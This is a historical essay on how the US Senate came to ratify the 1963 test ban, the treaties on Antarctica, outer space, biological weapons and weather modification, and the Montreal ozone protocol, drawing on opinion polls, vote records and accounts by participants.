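A week before the Moscow talks began, the Washington Post published the results of a national survey in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963). The survey asked people whether they favoured a test-ban agreement with the Russians, and why. The Democratic National Committee reprinted the findings.

| Position | Share of the public | Reasons or conditions |
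|---|---|---|
| In favour, without conditions | 47% | Find a way to end tests 16%, end the risk of atomic war 11%, cut fallout 10%, stop world suicide 6%, halt the cost of testing 4% |
| In favour, with conditions | 26% | If Russia keeps its word 11%, only with inspection 11%, if on American terms 4% |
| Opposed | 17% | Russia will break it 15%, the country can't be weak 2% |
| Not sure | 10% | |

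Supporters without conditions fell just short of a majority. Most of the 26 percent who attached conditions wanted some assurance that the Soviet Union would comply, and nearly all opponents expected it to cheat. Only 10 percent gave fallout as their reason. More may have worried about it, because each person seems to have been counted under only one reason, and some of the 16 percent who simply wanted an end to tests may have been thinking of fallout.

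Harris also asked what people now thought of Kennedy's 1961 decision to resume testing after the Soviets did. Eighty-two percent approved, 10 percent disapproved and 8 percent were not sure. The most common reason for approving, which 45 percent gave, was to stay ahead of Russia. Only 4 percent opposed the tests because they endangered health. Eight years after the survey of March 1955, most Americans still wanted an agreement and still wanted the United States to test if the other side did.

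In August 1963, 77 percent of Americans told Gallup that they had heard of the test ban treaty. Of these, 63 percent wanted the Senate to approve it, 17 percent did not and 20 percent had no opinion. About half of all adults had therefore heard of the treaty and favoured approval. Polls that described the treaty to everyone usually found more support, and Graham reports figures from 60-odd percent to above 80 percent.

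### From a likely defeat to 80 votes

In March 1963 Senator Frank Church of Idaho, a Democrat who wanted a test ban, told students at Harvard that the Senate probably would not approve one that year. The Harvard Crimson reported that he saw the real problem as many senators' belief that further tests might lead to a decisive technical breakthrough, and that the country would be safer seeking one than freezing the arms race where it stood, rather than the number of inspection stations. Church thought these senators were mistaken, because the United States had not exploited its nuclear monopoly after 1945 and probably would not exploit a new lead, but the Soviet Union might. On 24 September 1963 the Senate consented to a test ban treaty by 80 votes to 19.

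Church may still have been right about the treaty he had in mind, which was almost certainly a comprehensive ban, since the argument over inspection concerned underground tests. According to Graham, a private count of senators in May put such a ban ten votes short of two thirds, or about 57 in favour if all 100 senators voted. That same month Thomas Dodd, who had criticised a comprehensive ban, joined Hubert Humphrey in proposing a resolution for a limited one.

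Leaving out underground tests answered the objection that the Soviet Union could cheat, because the United States could detect tests in the other environments without sending inspectors into Soviet territory. It also answered the objection that the United States would lose future weapons, because the laboratories could keep testing underground. In Putnam's terms, the narrower text was within the range of agreements the Senate would accept, and it also suited a Soviet government that refused inspection.

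The administration consulted no members of Congress during the Moscow talks, but it began courting them as soon as the talks ended. It encouraged senators to represent the country at the signing. It also had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, whose opposition could have given doubtful senators a reason to vote no. The Chiefs asked for safeguards, including more underground testing and keeping the ability to resume atmospheric tests.

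In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), dated 8 August, Kennedy promised that the laboratories would stay active, that underground tests would continue and that the country would be ready to resume atmospheric testing if necessary. He pointed out that a party could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and that nobody could amend the treaty without the Senate's consent. He also reminded Republicans that Eisenhower had proposed this kind of treaty in 1959. Fallout was the third of his ten points, and he gave it much less space than military strength.

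Opponents considered these assurances inadequate. Teller told senators that the United States needed atmospheric tests, which underground tests could not replace, to develop a defence against missiles. He had argued for years that a ban would let the Soviet Union overtake the United States, perhaps by testing in secret. Kennedy replied that unlimited testing would help the Soviet Union and other countries too, and that any secret test large enough to matter would run a substantial risk of detection. The two men disagreed about whether a Soviet lead under the treaty was a greater risk than an arms race without it, and nobody could settle this in advance. Among people who told Gallup that the Senate should reject the treaty, 60 percent said they did not trust the Russians.

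Outside Congress, Cousins had been bringing together about 30 organisations since October 1962. He also worked with the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which campaigned for ratification. Graham notes that by late spring these groups had begun to emphasise that the treaty would also bind the Soviet Union. Their earlier campaigns had concentrated on fallout and on halting American tests, which had much less public support. Graham attributes the change more to luck than to close study of public opinion.

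Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, had been sceptical of the treaty. In September Kennedy repeated his assurances in a letter to Dirksen and the Democratic leader, Mike Mansfield. Dirksen read the letter to the Senate and announced that he would vote for the treaty. It needed 66 of the 99 votes cast and received 80.

### Four explanations

Several officials later credited protest for the treaty. The History News Network essay quotes Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC under Kennedy, on "persistent pressure" from movements and influential leaders around the world. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, named SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling as the main influences on the president. Both men were close to events, but they explain why Kennedy sought a treaty more than why 80 senators voted for it.

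Popular support alone cannot explain the timing, because about 65 percent of Americans already favoured an agreement in 1955, eight years before the treaty, compared with 73 percent in July 1963. Support probably did matter once a treaty existed. Graham points out that 23 senators had consistently voted against Kennedy on related issues, so opponents needed only about a dozen more votes to win. He believes that polls published after the negotiations persuaded possible opponents that they had nothing to gain from a long fight. He infers this from the timing of the polls and the number of votes, and does not quote senators who said so. His view is consistent with the answers that respondents to a Minnesota poll gave in August 1963 about what would win or lose Kennedy votes in 1964. Ten percent named the treaty as a help and 1 percent as a harm.

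Graham also proposes as a general rule that presidents can ignore a majority below 60 percent for a time, but support above 70 percent deters opponents from fighting at all. He developed this rule from four arms control cases, including this one, so the test ban illustrates the rule but can't independently confirm it. Kennedy reasoned in the other direction in his *Statement by the President Following the Senate Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), calling the senators' wide support evidence that the public supported the treaty.

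The missile crisis helps explain why both leaders wanted an agreement in 1963, but it does not explain the Senate vote very well, since the count in May, seven months after the crisis, still showed that a comprehensive ban would fail.

The effect of presidential leadership is harder to judge. A majority already supported a ban before Kennedy's speech. Leadership seems to have had more influence on educated opinion. Graham found that college graduates favoured testing more than other Americans did until Eisenhower changed his policy, and that afterwards they supported a ban more strongly than the rest of the public. Kennedy's most useful work in 1963 was probably with a few people whose reservations he could address directly, including the Joint Chiefs, Dirksen and Eisenhower.

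The best-supported explanation for ratification is that the treaty was narrowed. A comprehensive ban had about 57 votes in May and the limited treaty received 80 in September, though some of the difference must be due to the June speech, the safeguards and the summer's polls. Dodd supported a limited ban before any of these. Graham suspects that Kennedy gave up the comprehensive ban too easily because Kennedy did not know how many Americans wanted an agreement, and some of Kennedy's advisers recalled that he later regretted it. But Kennedy would still have needed ten more senators, and Khrushchev would have had to accept inspectors.

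### Testing moves underground

The treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963, after all three original parties had ratified it. Radioactivity in the atmosphere then fell substantially. But France and China had not signed. China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*.

The arms race continued. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests "a routine event". The safeguards that won over the Joint Chiefs had committed the United States to such tests. Some underground explosions also leaked radiation, most seriously at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The treaty allowed underground tests only if the fallout stayed inside the testing country, and Graham says both sides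 broke this rule many times without much political controversy.

The treaty also removed the part of testing that ordinary people could see and fear. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer describes a nationwide fallout scare before 1963 and a loss of public interest in nuclear weapons afterwards. Governments did not finish negotiating a comprehensive ban until 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999.

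## Antarctica, space, biological weapons and weather modification, 1959–1980

Most Americans had heard of the test ban treaty when the Senate voted on it, but far fewer seem to have followed the treaties of the same period on Antarctica, outer space, biological weapons and the military use of the weather. The Senate consented to all four between 1960 and 1979, three of them with at most one vote against. A common explanation is that governments don't mind giving up weapons of little military value. Biological weapons are the best test of this, because the United States had a stockpile to destroy.

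### Antarctica and outer space

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica in the 1950s. EBSCO's *Antarctic Treaty System (ATS)* traces the Antarctic Treaty to fears that they would quarrel once the International Geophysical Year, a programme of joint research, ended in 1958. The US State Department opened talks with eleven other governments, and after more than a year all twelve signed the treaty in December 1959. They agreed to keep military bases and weapons tests out of Antarctica. According to PNND, a network of legislators who work on nuclear disarmament, they also banned nuclear explosions and radioactive waste there. The treaty did not require the claimants to give up their claims or any government to remove a weapon it had deployed.

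The Senate Foreign Relations Committee unanimously approved the Antarctic Treaty after a closed meeting in June 1960, according to a New Zealand newspaper, the Press (1960). But Senator Clair Engle, a California Democrat, called it a betrayal of American interests and a triumph for the Soviet Union, according to Myhre, in *Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meetings*. On 10 August Engle moved to postpone consideration of the treaty until January 1961 and lost by 56 votes to 29, according to Voteview's database of congressional votes (*86th Congress > Senate > Vote 389*). The same 29 senators could have defeated the treaty itself, because consent required two thirds of those voting, or 57 of 85. Some of them probably wanted only a delay, since the Senate did consent, and the United States ratified the treaty on 18 August.

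The Outer Space Treaty passed the Senate more easily. President Johnson submitted it in February 1967, less than two weeks after the signing, and the Senate voted on 25 April. Time's *Foreign Relations* gave the result as 88 to 0, although Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 72* lists one vote against. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the parties promised not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or on the moon, and not to build bases or test weapons on any celestial body. They could still use spy satellites and fire missiles through space. NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* notes that the treaty has no specific measures for compliance. Neither superpower had stationed nuclear weapons in orbit, so each gave up only a future option.

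### Dead sheep and a policy review

The United States had a large biological weapons programme. Since the Second World War the Army had been developing ways to spread anthrax, tularemia and other diseases, and it kept the resulting weapons in refrigerated stores. An accident with a chemical weapon drew attention to this work. In March 1968 several thousand sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, soon after a jet had sprayed nerve agent there. The Army first denied any connection and later paid compensation.

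Journalists and a few members of Congress began to ask what else the Army was testing. The reporter Seymour Hersh published a book on chemical and biological weapons in 1968. After a television documentary in February 1969, Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, demanded answers from the Army. That spring he publicised the Army's plan to send old gas munitions across the country by train and sink them in the Atlantic.

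It is hard to say how much of this reached the public. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), people generally saw biological weapons as "unknown mysteries" and as something like napalm and Agent Orange. The foundation exists to promote Nixon's reputation, so it has some reason to portray him as ahead of public opinion. But the confusion it describes is plausible. Neither was a biological weapon, since napalm is an incendiary and Agent Orange was a chemical herbicide, but both were in the news because of Vietnam. Pollsters had asked about nuclear testing dozens of times but seem to have asked little about germ warfare. People who worried about the subject were probably thinking mainly of nerve gas, and secrecy kept them from knowing which diseases the Army had turned into weapons.

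Criticism in Congress led Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, to ask for a policy review, which the White House ordered in a memorandum dated 28 May 1969. The memorandum is in the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*, along with documents that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, circulated privately during the review. Meselson had known Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, at Harvard.

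Meselson opposed germ weapons on strategic grounds as well as for their cruelty. He argued that they added little to American strength because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germ weapons were also far cheaper than nuclear weapons. If American scientists perfected them, other countries could copy the results, and governments that could never afford a nuclear arsenal would have a way to kill large numbers of Americans. On this view, the Army's programme was making the country less safe, perhaps especially if it succeeded.

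A panel of the president's science advisers also recommended giving up biological weapons, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to use them. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons completely and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. Meselson had circulated a paper on toxins the month before, though the timing does not prove that it influenced anyone. Nixon kept the chemical stockpile and promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal gas.

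A president can stop an American weapons programme without a Senate vote. Nixon stopped the biological weapons programme this way more than two years before governments signed a treaty banning such weapons.

### Two treaties wait for tear gas

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, then dropped the demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and to destroy any they have.

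The Senate did not vote on the Biological Weapons Convention for more than two years, mainly because of a dispute over the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of gas and germs in war. The protocol's supporters had withdrawn it from the Senate floor in 1926, and Nixon sent it back to the Senate in August 1970. By then, Time counted 85 parties, including China, the Soviet Union and every NATO member except the United States. But William Rogers, the secretary of state, attached a statement that the protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. The UN General Assembly had already taken the opposite view in December 1969, when it voted by 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that the protocol covered all chemical agents of war.

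Senators on the Foreign Relations Committee were also divided. After hearings in March 1971, the committee asked the administration to reconsider and held back the protocol until it had an answer. The convention then had to wait for action on the protocol.

In December 1974, President Ford sent his arms control director, Fred Iklé, to testify. Iklé's *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* reaffirmed the American reading of the Geneva Protocol, that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides. But he added that if the Senate consented, the president would give up most uses of both as national policy, with a separate rule for each. Senators who wanted the two weapons out of American wars got most of what they wanted, and the administration did not have to concede the legal point.

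| Weapon | What the United States gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Germs and toxins | All weapons and stockpiles | Research on defence |
| Lethal gas | First use | Its stockpile, and the right to retaliate |
| Herbicides | First use in war | Clearing plants inside bases and around their immediate perimeters |
| Tear gas | First use in war, except to save lives | Controlling rioting prisoners, attacks behind civilian shields, rescuing aircrew, and protecting convoys behind the lines |

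Iklé also had to explain why the United States should join the convention when, as he admitted, compliance was difficult to verify in "relatively closed societies", especially with the ban on development. He said that the weapons' military usefulness was "dubious at best", so the ban would not deprive the United States of a workable option and verification mattered less. He also called the weapons morally repugnant and argued that, without a ban, advances in biology might make governments suspicious of each other and start a secret competition.

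Iklé's most practical argument was that if the Senate refused to ratify the convention, other countries would have no legal duty to give up their biological weapons, while the United States, which had already destroyed its own, would still have none. The convention could take effect only after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and at least 19 other countries had ratified it. About 36 countries had already done so, and Iklé said Britain and the Soviet Union were close to ratifying, so the Senate was one of the last obstacles.

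On 16 December, six days after the hearing, the Senate consented to both treaties. Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1116* shows 90 votes to none for the protocol, and *Vote 1117* shows the same for the convention. These figures may overstate how much senators cared, because *Vote 1118* and *Vote 1119* show the same total for a convention on maritime traffic and a consular agreement with Bulgaria. The matching totals suggest that senators voted once on a batch of treaties and clerks recorded the result under each, as the Senate sometimes does with uncontroversial business. If so, the Senate was treating the convention, which banned an entire class of weapons, as routine by the time it reached the floor.

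Ford signed both instruments of ratification on 22 January 1975. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he congratulated Congress and the American people on "backing and supporting action of this kind", but there is little sign that many people outside Congress had noticed. The organised pressure came from a fairly small group of scientists, lawyers and legislators. A letter from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1974) shows that its staff were sending Meselson material on the Geneva Protocol nearly a month before the hearing.

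### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union ratified the convention too, and it took effect in March 1975. By then Soviet officials had set up Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical business while developing biological weapons for the armed forces. The wider Soviet programme grew much larger than the American one had ever been, eventually employing tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

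In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, whom American officials consulted, at first thought this might be true. In the early 1990s he led a team to the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

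The convention had no inspectors. A party that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Iklé judged the need for verification mainly by what the United States would lose by complying, and since it would lose little, he thought the risk acceptable. This reasoning holds if every government thinks the weapons are useless, but Soviet officials evidently did not. They may also have misread American intentions. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's announcement was a lie and that the Americans were still working in secret. An inspection system might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme. But insisting on one might have prevented any agreement, because the Soviet government had not accepted as much inspection as Washington wanted in the test ban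 talks.

Iklé warned senators that the convention should not become a precedent for other treaties with weak verification. He thought biological weapons were a special case because they were so unattractive to use.

### Rain over the Ho Chi Minh trail

A newspaper report started the push for a treaty on weather modification. In March 1971 the columnist Jack Anderson wrote that the Air Force was making rain over the Ho Chi Minh trail, the North Vietnamese supply and troop routes through Laos to the south. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird denied part of the story in April 1972, telling senators that "we have never engaged in that type of activity over Northern Vietnam", a statement reproduced in *1978 ENMOD Convention on the Prohibition of Military and Other Hostile Use* (2016). The New York Times published a longer account in July, and that month Senator Claiborne Pell, a Democrat from Rhode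 Island, held hearings on a proposal for a treaty.

The full facts came out in a secret briefing in March 1974, which Pell's subcommittee made public two months later. The transcript is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Weather Modification* (1974). Between 1967 and July 1972, aircraft flew 2,602 missions and dropped more than 47,000 cartridges of silver or lead iodide into clouds. These chemicals make water droplets freeze, releasing heat that makes the cloud rise and draw in more moist air until it collapses as rain. The Air Force wanted to lengthen the rainy season so that roads stayed muddy, hillsides slid and river crossings washed away.

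Nobody could show that the seeding had worked. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it had raised rainfall by up to 30 percent in limited areas, but there were too few ground stations to check. Sensors in eastern Laos detected more than 9,000 enemy movements a week at the start of April 1971 and fewer than 900 by the end of June, but the natural monsoon arrived and several tropical storms crossed the region during the same weeks. The briefer, Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster, called the results "limited and unverifiable". He said the programme had continued because it seemed to help and cost only about 3.6 million dollars a year.

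The secrecy was out of proportion to these results. Dennis Doolin, the Pentagon official responsible for East Asia, testified that he had learned of the programme from Anderson's column because he had no clearance for it. When he asked whether it was taking rain from Thai rice fields, someone told him that it was not and that he should not pursue the matter. Laird corrected his own testimony in January 1974, writing that he had only just learned that cloud seeding had taken place over North Vietnam in 1967 and 1968, before he took office. Pell remarked that there would have been "far less feeling about it" if the programme had not been secret. He was probably right, so the deception may have helped the treaty more than the rainmaking itself.

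### From Pell's resolution to the convention

The Senate adopted Pell's resolution in July 1973, by about 80 votes to ten as he remembered it. It urged the government to seek a treaty and included a draft that would have banned all use of environmental change as a weapon and any research for that purpose. The draft covered rain, fog and hail as well as climate, earthquakes and ocean currents, although several of these techniques did not exist. Pell argued that unless governments restricted the existing methods, they risked the development of far more dangerous ones with unknown consequences.

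The administration did not want to commit itself. According to FAS, it had renounced hostile changes to the climate in July 1972, even if they became feasible, but nobody yet knew how to change the climate deliberately. Pell said the armed services opposed any wider policy because they wanted to keep their options open. By January 1974, six months after the Senate vote, the White House had only ordered the Pentagon to study the question. According to the Carnegie Council's *Environmental War*, Gilbert Gude, a Republican congressman, believed that the rainmaking in Vietnam had led the United States to weaken a statement on climate modification at the 1972 UN environment conference in Stockholm.

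Pell's draft also had critics outside the Pentagon. Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor who had long worried about weather control, told the subcommittee that the draft was both too broad and too narrow. It would have banned clearing fog from a battlefield, which he thought no worse than other legal tactics and perhaps more humane, since raining on people was kinder than bombing them. But it did not cover a country that changed its own climate for peaceful reasons and ruined its neighbour's harvests. He feared people would believe the treaty had dealt with the danger when it had left out the largest part. He wanted to ban very large or lasting changes unless the countries likely to suffer had agreed to them.

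The final treaty came partway toward Taubenfeld's position. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in July 1974 to hold talks and presented identical drafts in August 1975, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. The Environmental Modification Convention, signed in May 1977, prohibits hostile use only if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months or about a season. The convention does not ban research or restrict peaceful projects, so Taubenfeld's main worry remained.

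The convention may not have stopped the programme that inspired it. Soyster testified that a seeded storm usually lasted about half an hour and might, in ideal conditions, cover an area 20 miles across, or roughly 800 square kilometres. The largest storms might have qualified as widespread, but most would not have. One lawyer could argue that six rainy seasons of seeding counted as one long-lasting operation, while another could argue that muddy roads were not the kind of damage the treaty meant.

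President Carter sent the convention to the Senate in September 1978 with a message that credited the 1973 resolution and a growing awareness of the need to protect the environment (Carter, 1978). The Senate consented by 98 votes to 0 on 28 November 1979, according to Voteview's *96th Congress > Senate > Vote 433*, and the convention bound the United States from January 1980. About ten senators had opposed the 1973 resolution, but none voted against the convention. Some of them had left the Senate, but the text had also changed. The resolution called for a ban on all environmental weapons and research on them, while the treaty restricted only large effects that no army could yet produce reliably. Experts still did not know whether weather or climate weapons would ever work, and this uncertainty seems to have made the treaty easier to accept.

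### How much were the weapons worth?

Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor in whether a weapon can be banned, but they add that states weigh it against how horrible the weapon seems, and that it is too simple to say only useless weapons can be banned. These treaties largely fit their account. No country had orbiting bombs to give up, cloud seeding had produced little, and Iklé gave the low military value of biological weapons as his first reason for accepting a ban without verification.

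The dispute over tear gas and herbicides is better evidence because it allows a comparison within a single ratification, in which the same committee considered all these weapons during the same years. Biological weapons, which the Army no longer had, caused no serious argument. Tear gas and herbicides were far less deadly, but American troops were using them, and disagreement over them delayed both treaties for years. The administration conceded only after American troops had left Vietnam, and even then it kept the uses that commanders valued most. If horror had mattered more than usefulness, the milder weapons should have been easier to ban.

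Treaties restricting things of little military value could still meet opposition in the Senate. Twenty-nine senators wanted to postpone the Antarctic Treaty, even though it did not require the United States to give up any weapons. Senator Engle objected on the grounds of national interests and Soviet gains.

A stronger objection is that a weapon's military value is a matter of judgement. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that Nixon cancelled the American programme just when it "had finally reached fruition" after 25 years. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, the Army had shown that agents sprayed from aircraft could infect monkeys on boats far downwind. The Joint Chiefs thought the weapons were worth keeping, and Soviet officials thought they justified a vast secret effort. Iklé could call their usefulness dubious in 1974 partly because scientists outside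 the armed services had won the argument in 1969.

Meselson asked officials to consider what would happen if everyone had biological weapons. By that test, even a weapon that works can be a bad choice if it is cheap to copy and its owner is already stronger than its rivals. Nixon seems to have reasoned in a similar way. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so it did not need germs of its own.

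But scientists' influence had limits. Many of the same people had campaigned against tear gas and herbicides since the mid-1960s, and in 1967 about 5,000 scientists signed a petition to President Johnson criticising their use in Vietnam. Neither Johnson nor Nixon gave them up during the fighting. Advisers had much less success changing a president's mind about weapons that soldiers were using every day than about a weapon whose value was disputed.

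Senators had little left to judge when they considered the Biological Weapons Convention in 1974. A Republican president had closed the US biological weapons programme five years earlier, and the country had destroyed its weapons. A senator who opposed the convention would have had to argue for rebuilding the programme or for leaving the Soviet Union legally free to have such weapons.

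## The ozone treaty, 1974–1990

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that companies were selling in growing amounts, whereas the United States had little left to give up when the Senate approved the treaties on germ weapons and weather modification. Companies used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, to cool refrigerators and offices, make plastic foam and clean circuit boards. Governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs to protect the ozone layer, although nobody had yet shown that the layer was thinning over the places where most people live. In March 1988 the Senate consented to ratification by 83 votes to none.

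### The Molina–Rowland hypothesis

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Nearly 90 percent of it lies in the stratosphere, between 10 and 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. According to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a briefing from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, only about three in every ten million molecules in the atmosphere are ozone.

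CFCs seemed like ideal industrial chemicals. They don't burn, poison people or corrode metal, and they cost little to make. Companies first used them as a safer refrigerant, and by the early 1970s their largest use was as the propellant in aerosol cans.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) after they are sprayed from a can. CFCs react with almost nothing in the lower air, and rain does not remove them, so they drift slowly up to the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light there splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. That oxygen atom then combines with a loose one to form more ordinary oxygen, which frees the chlorine to react with another ozone molecule. Because the reaction does not use up the chlorine,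 a single chlorine atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules. Some CFCs also last for over a century, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites a 1971 estimate that losing 1 percent of the ozone would cause another 7,000 cases of skin cancer a year. The new hypothesis therefore linked hair spray to a disease that everybody had heard of.

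### American shoppers and the aerosol ban

An executive of DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". But the company promised to stop making CFCs if anyone showed that they threatened health.

After heavy news coverage, many Americans stopped buying aerosols without waiting for proof, and demand for spray cans fell by more than half. Richard Benedick, later the chief American negotiator, said in a 2001 address that the domestic market for CFC sprays had collapsed before the government regulated them. He credited scientists, legislators and environmental groups with keeping the subject in the news. Sunstein points out that skin cancer was easy to imagine and that giving up spray cans required little sacrifice. The boycott is good evidence that Americans knew about the danger and cared enough to change a habit, but it does not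 show that they would have given up their refrigerators.

In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health. The EPA did not have to prove that any damage had occurred. In 1978 it banned CFCs from all but essential aerosols, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 percent. The United States had accounted for almost half the world's CFC use. According to a DuPont position statement, world production stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983.

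The case for stricter limits then seemed to weaken. In 1981 a chemical industry paper published by the United Nations Environment Programme described three statistical studies of ozone measurements from the 1970s, one by DuPont and the other two by researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin. All three estimated a slight rise in ozone, mostly too small to distinguish from no change. The next year, members of the American delegation to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew in 1982.

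### A convention without limits

Most European governments had rejected a ban like the American one and preferred voluntary codes. Their industries warned of losing tens of thousands of jobs, and the European public was fairly indifferent. CFC exports earned Britain substantial foreign currency, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) said that company executives often sat on official European delegations, and that his team once found a European Community negotiating instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Benedick was not a neutral witness, since he had spent months arguing with these delegations, but Sunstein also describes European policy as heavily influenced by companies.

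In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to ban CFCs in aerosols, as it had already done. Such a treaty would have cost Americans almost nothing, and the Europeans refused.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It was a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later agreements called protocols. It committed its parties to research, monitoring and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. This disappointed many people who wanted controls, but it allowed governments that disagreed about the danger to join the same treaty and keep talking.

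Two months later, three British scientists reported that early-spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen about 40 percent below its 1960s level. They had hesitated to publish such an extraordinary result. Benedick says American and Japanese satellites had missed the loss because their computers automatically discarded readings so far below what the models predicted. The "ozone hole" made news around the world. The British government, which still opposed strict controls, stopped funding the research that year, and the American chemical manufacturers' association paid for it instead. Its members hoped controls would prove unnecessary but also wanted to settle the question.

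### What was still unproven in September 1987

In his testimony, Benedick listed the gaps in the evidence. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, which include most of Europe, China and the United States. At existing levels of emissions, the computer models did not predict a global loss for at least another twenty years. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease. Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause.

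David Fahey, an American government scientist, was on a research flight into the ozone hole the month diplomats met in Montreal. He told Chemnick (*How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*, 2022) that there were several competing theories about the hole and that governments signed "without knowing for sure" what was causing it.

Experts were less divided than these facts may suggest. In his 2001 address, Benedick called the theory "robust" and said the likely consequences of losing the ozone layer had been strikingly clear to the negotiators. Starting in 1984, about 150 scientists from several countries spent more than a year reviewing the subject, and their assessment concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. Many experts therefore agreed about what would happen if emissions kept rising, although nobody had proved that CFCs had already caused harm.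 One early sign of harm appeared before the signing. According to a timeline from NJIT, a university in New Jersey, a NASA scientist reported in June 1987 that satellite data showed a 4 percent loss of ozone over the previous seven years. The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group, began checking this finding.

### American industry accepts a treaty

In September 1986, a year before the signing, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy announced that it would accept international controls. The Alliance was a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs. DuPont called for limits on world production the same month. Neither had accepted that CFCs were doing damage, and DuPont still argued that there was no imminent hazard.

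Historians have not settled why the companies changed their position. Sunstein suggests that DuPont worried about its reputation and earned little from CFCs. That summer, manufacturers had said safe substitutes might be possible if customers paid enough, and American companies had a head start on developing them. European officials suspected that the Americans had already invented substitutes in secret.

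American companies also had a reason to want a treaty even if they doubted the science, provided that it bound other countries too. According to the National Security Archive (2024), which has published the internal records of the dispute, officials expected the courts to force the EPA to cut CFCs at home if the talks failed. American producers would then have faced limits that their European competitors escaped. In Putnam's terms, having no treaty had become much worse for American industry. DuPont insisted on broad participation so that production would not move to countries outside the agreement.

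But the companies had agreed only to limit growth. When formal talks opened in Geneva in December 1986, the American delegation proposed cutting CFCs by 95 percent.

### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

In early 1987 Donald Hodel, the secretary of the interior, led an attempt by several departments to reverse the American position. His allies included officials from the Commerce Department and the White House budget office. They questioned the science and opposed cutting CFCs by more than 20 percent. Paul Gigot, a journalist then working at the White House, asked in a memo whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified reducing CFCs at all. He warned that it would end up allied with Germany's Green Party. Under this pressure, according to NJIT's timeline, the delegation lowered its proposed cut from 95 percent to 50 percent in April.

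By 80 votes to 2, the Senate asked Reagan to seek an immediate freeze on ozone-depleting chemicals, a prompt reduction of at least 50 percent and eventually their virtual elimination. American negotiators therefore knew months before the signing that the Senate would probably accept a strict treaty. Kennedy's officials had been much less certain of Senate support for a nuclear test ban in the spring of 1963.

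In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had at first been sceptical of regulation, sent its estimates to the White House. A freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30 percent cut, which Hodel's group was fighting hardest to remove, would save another 78,700 lives, only about 7 percent of the total, but also appeared worthwhile.

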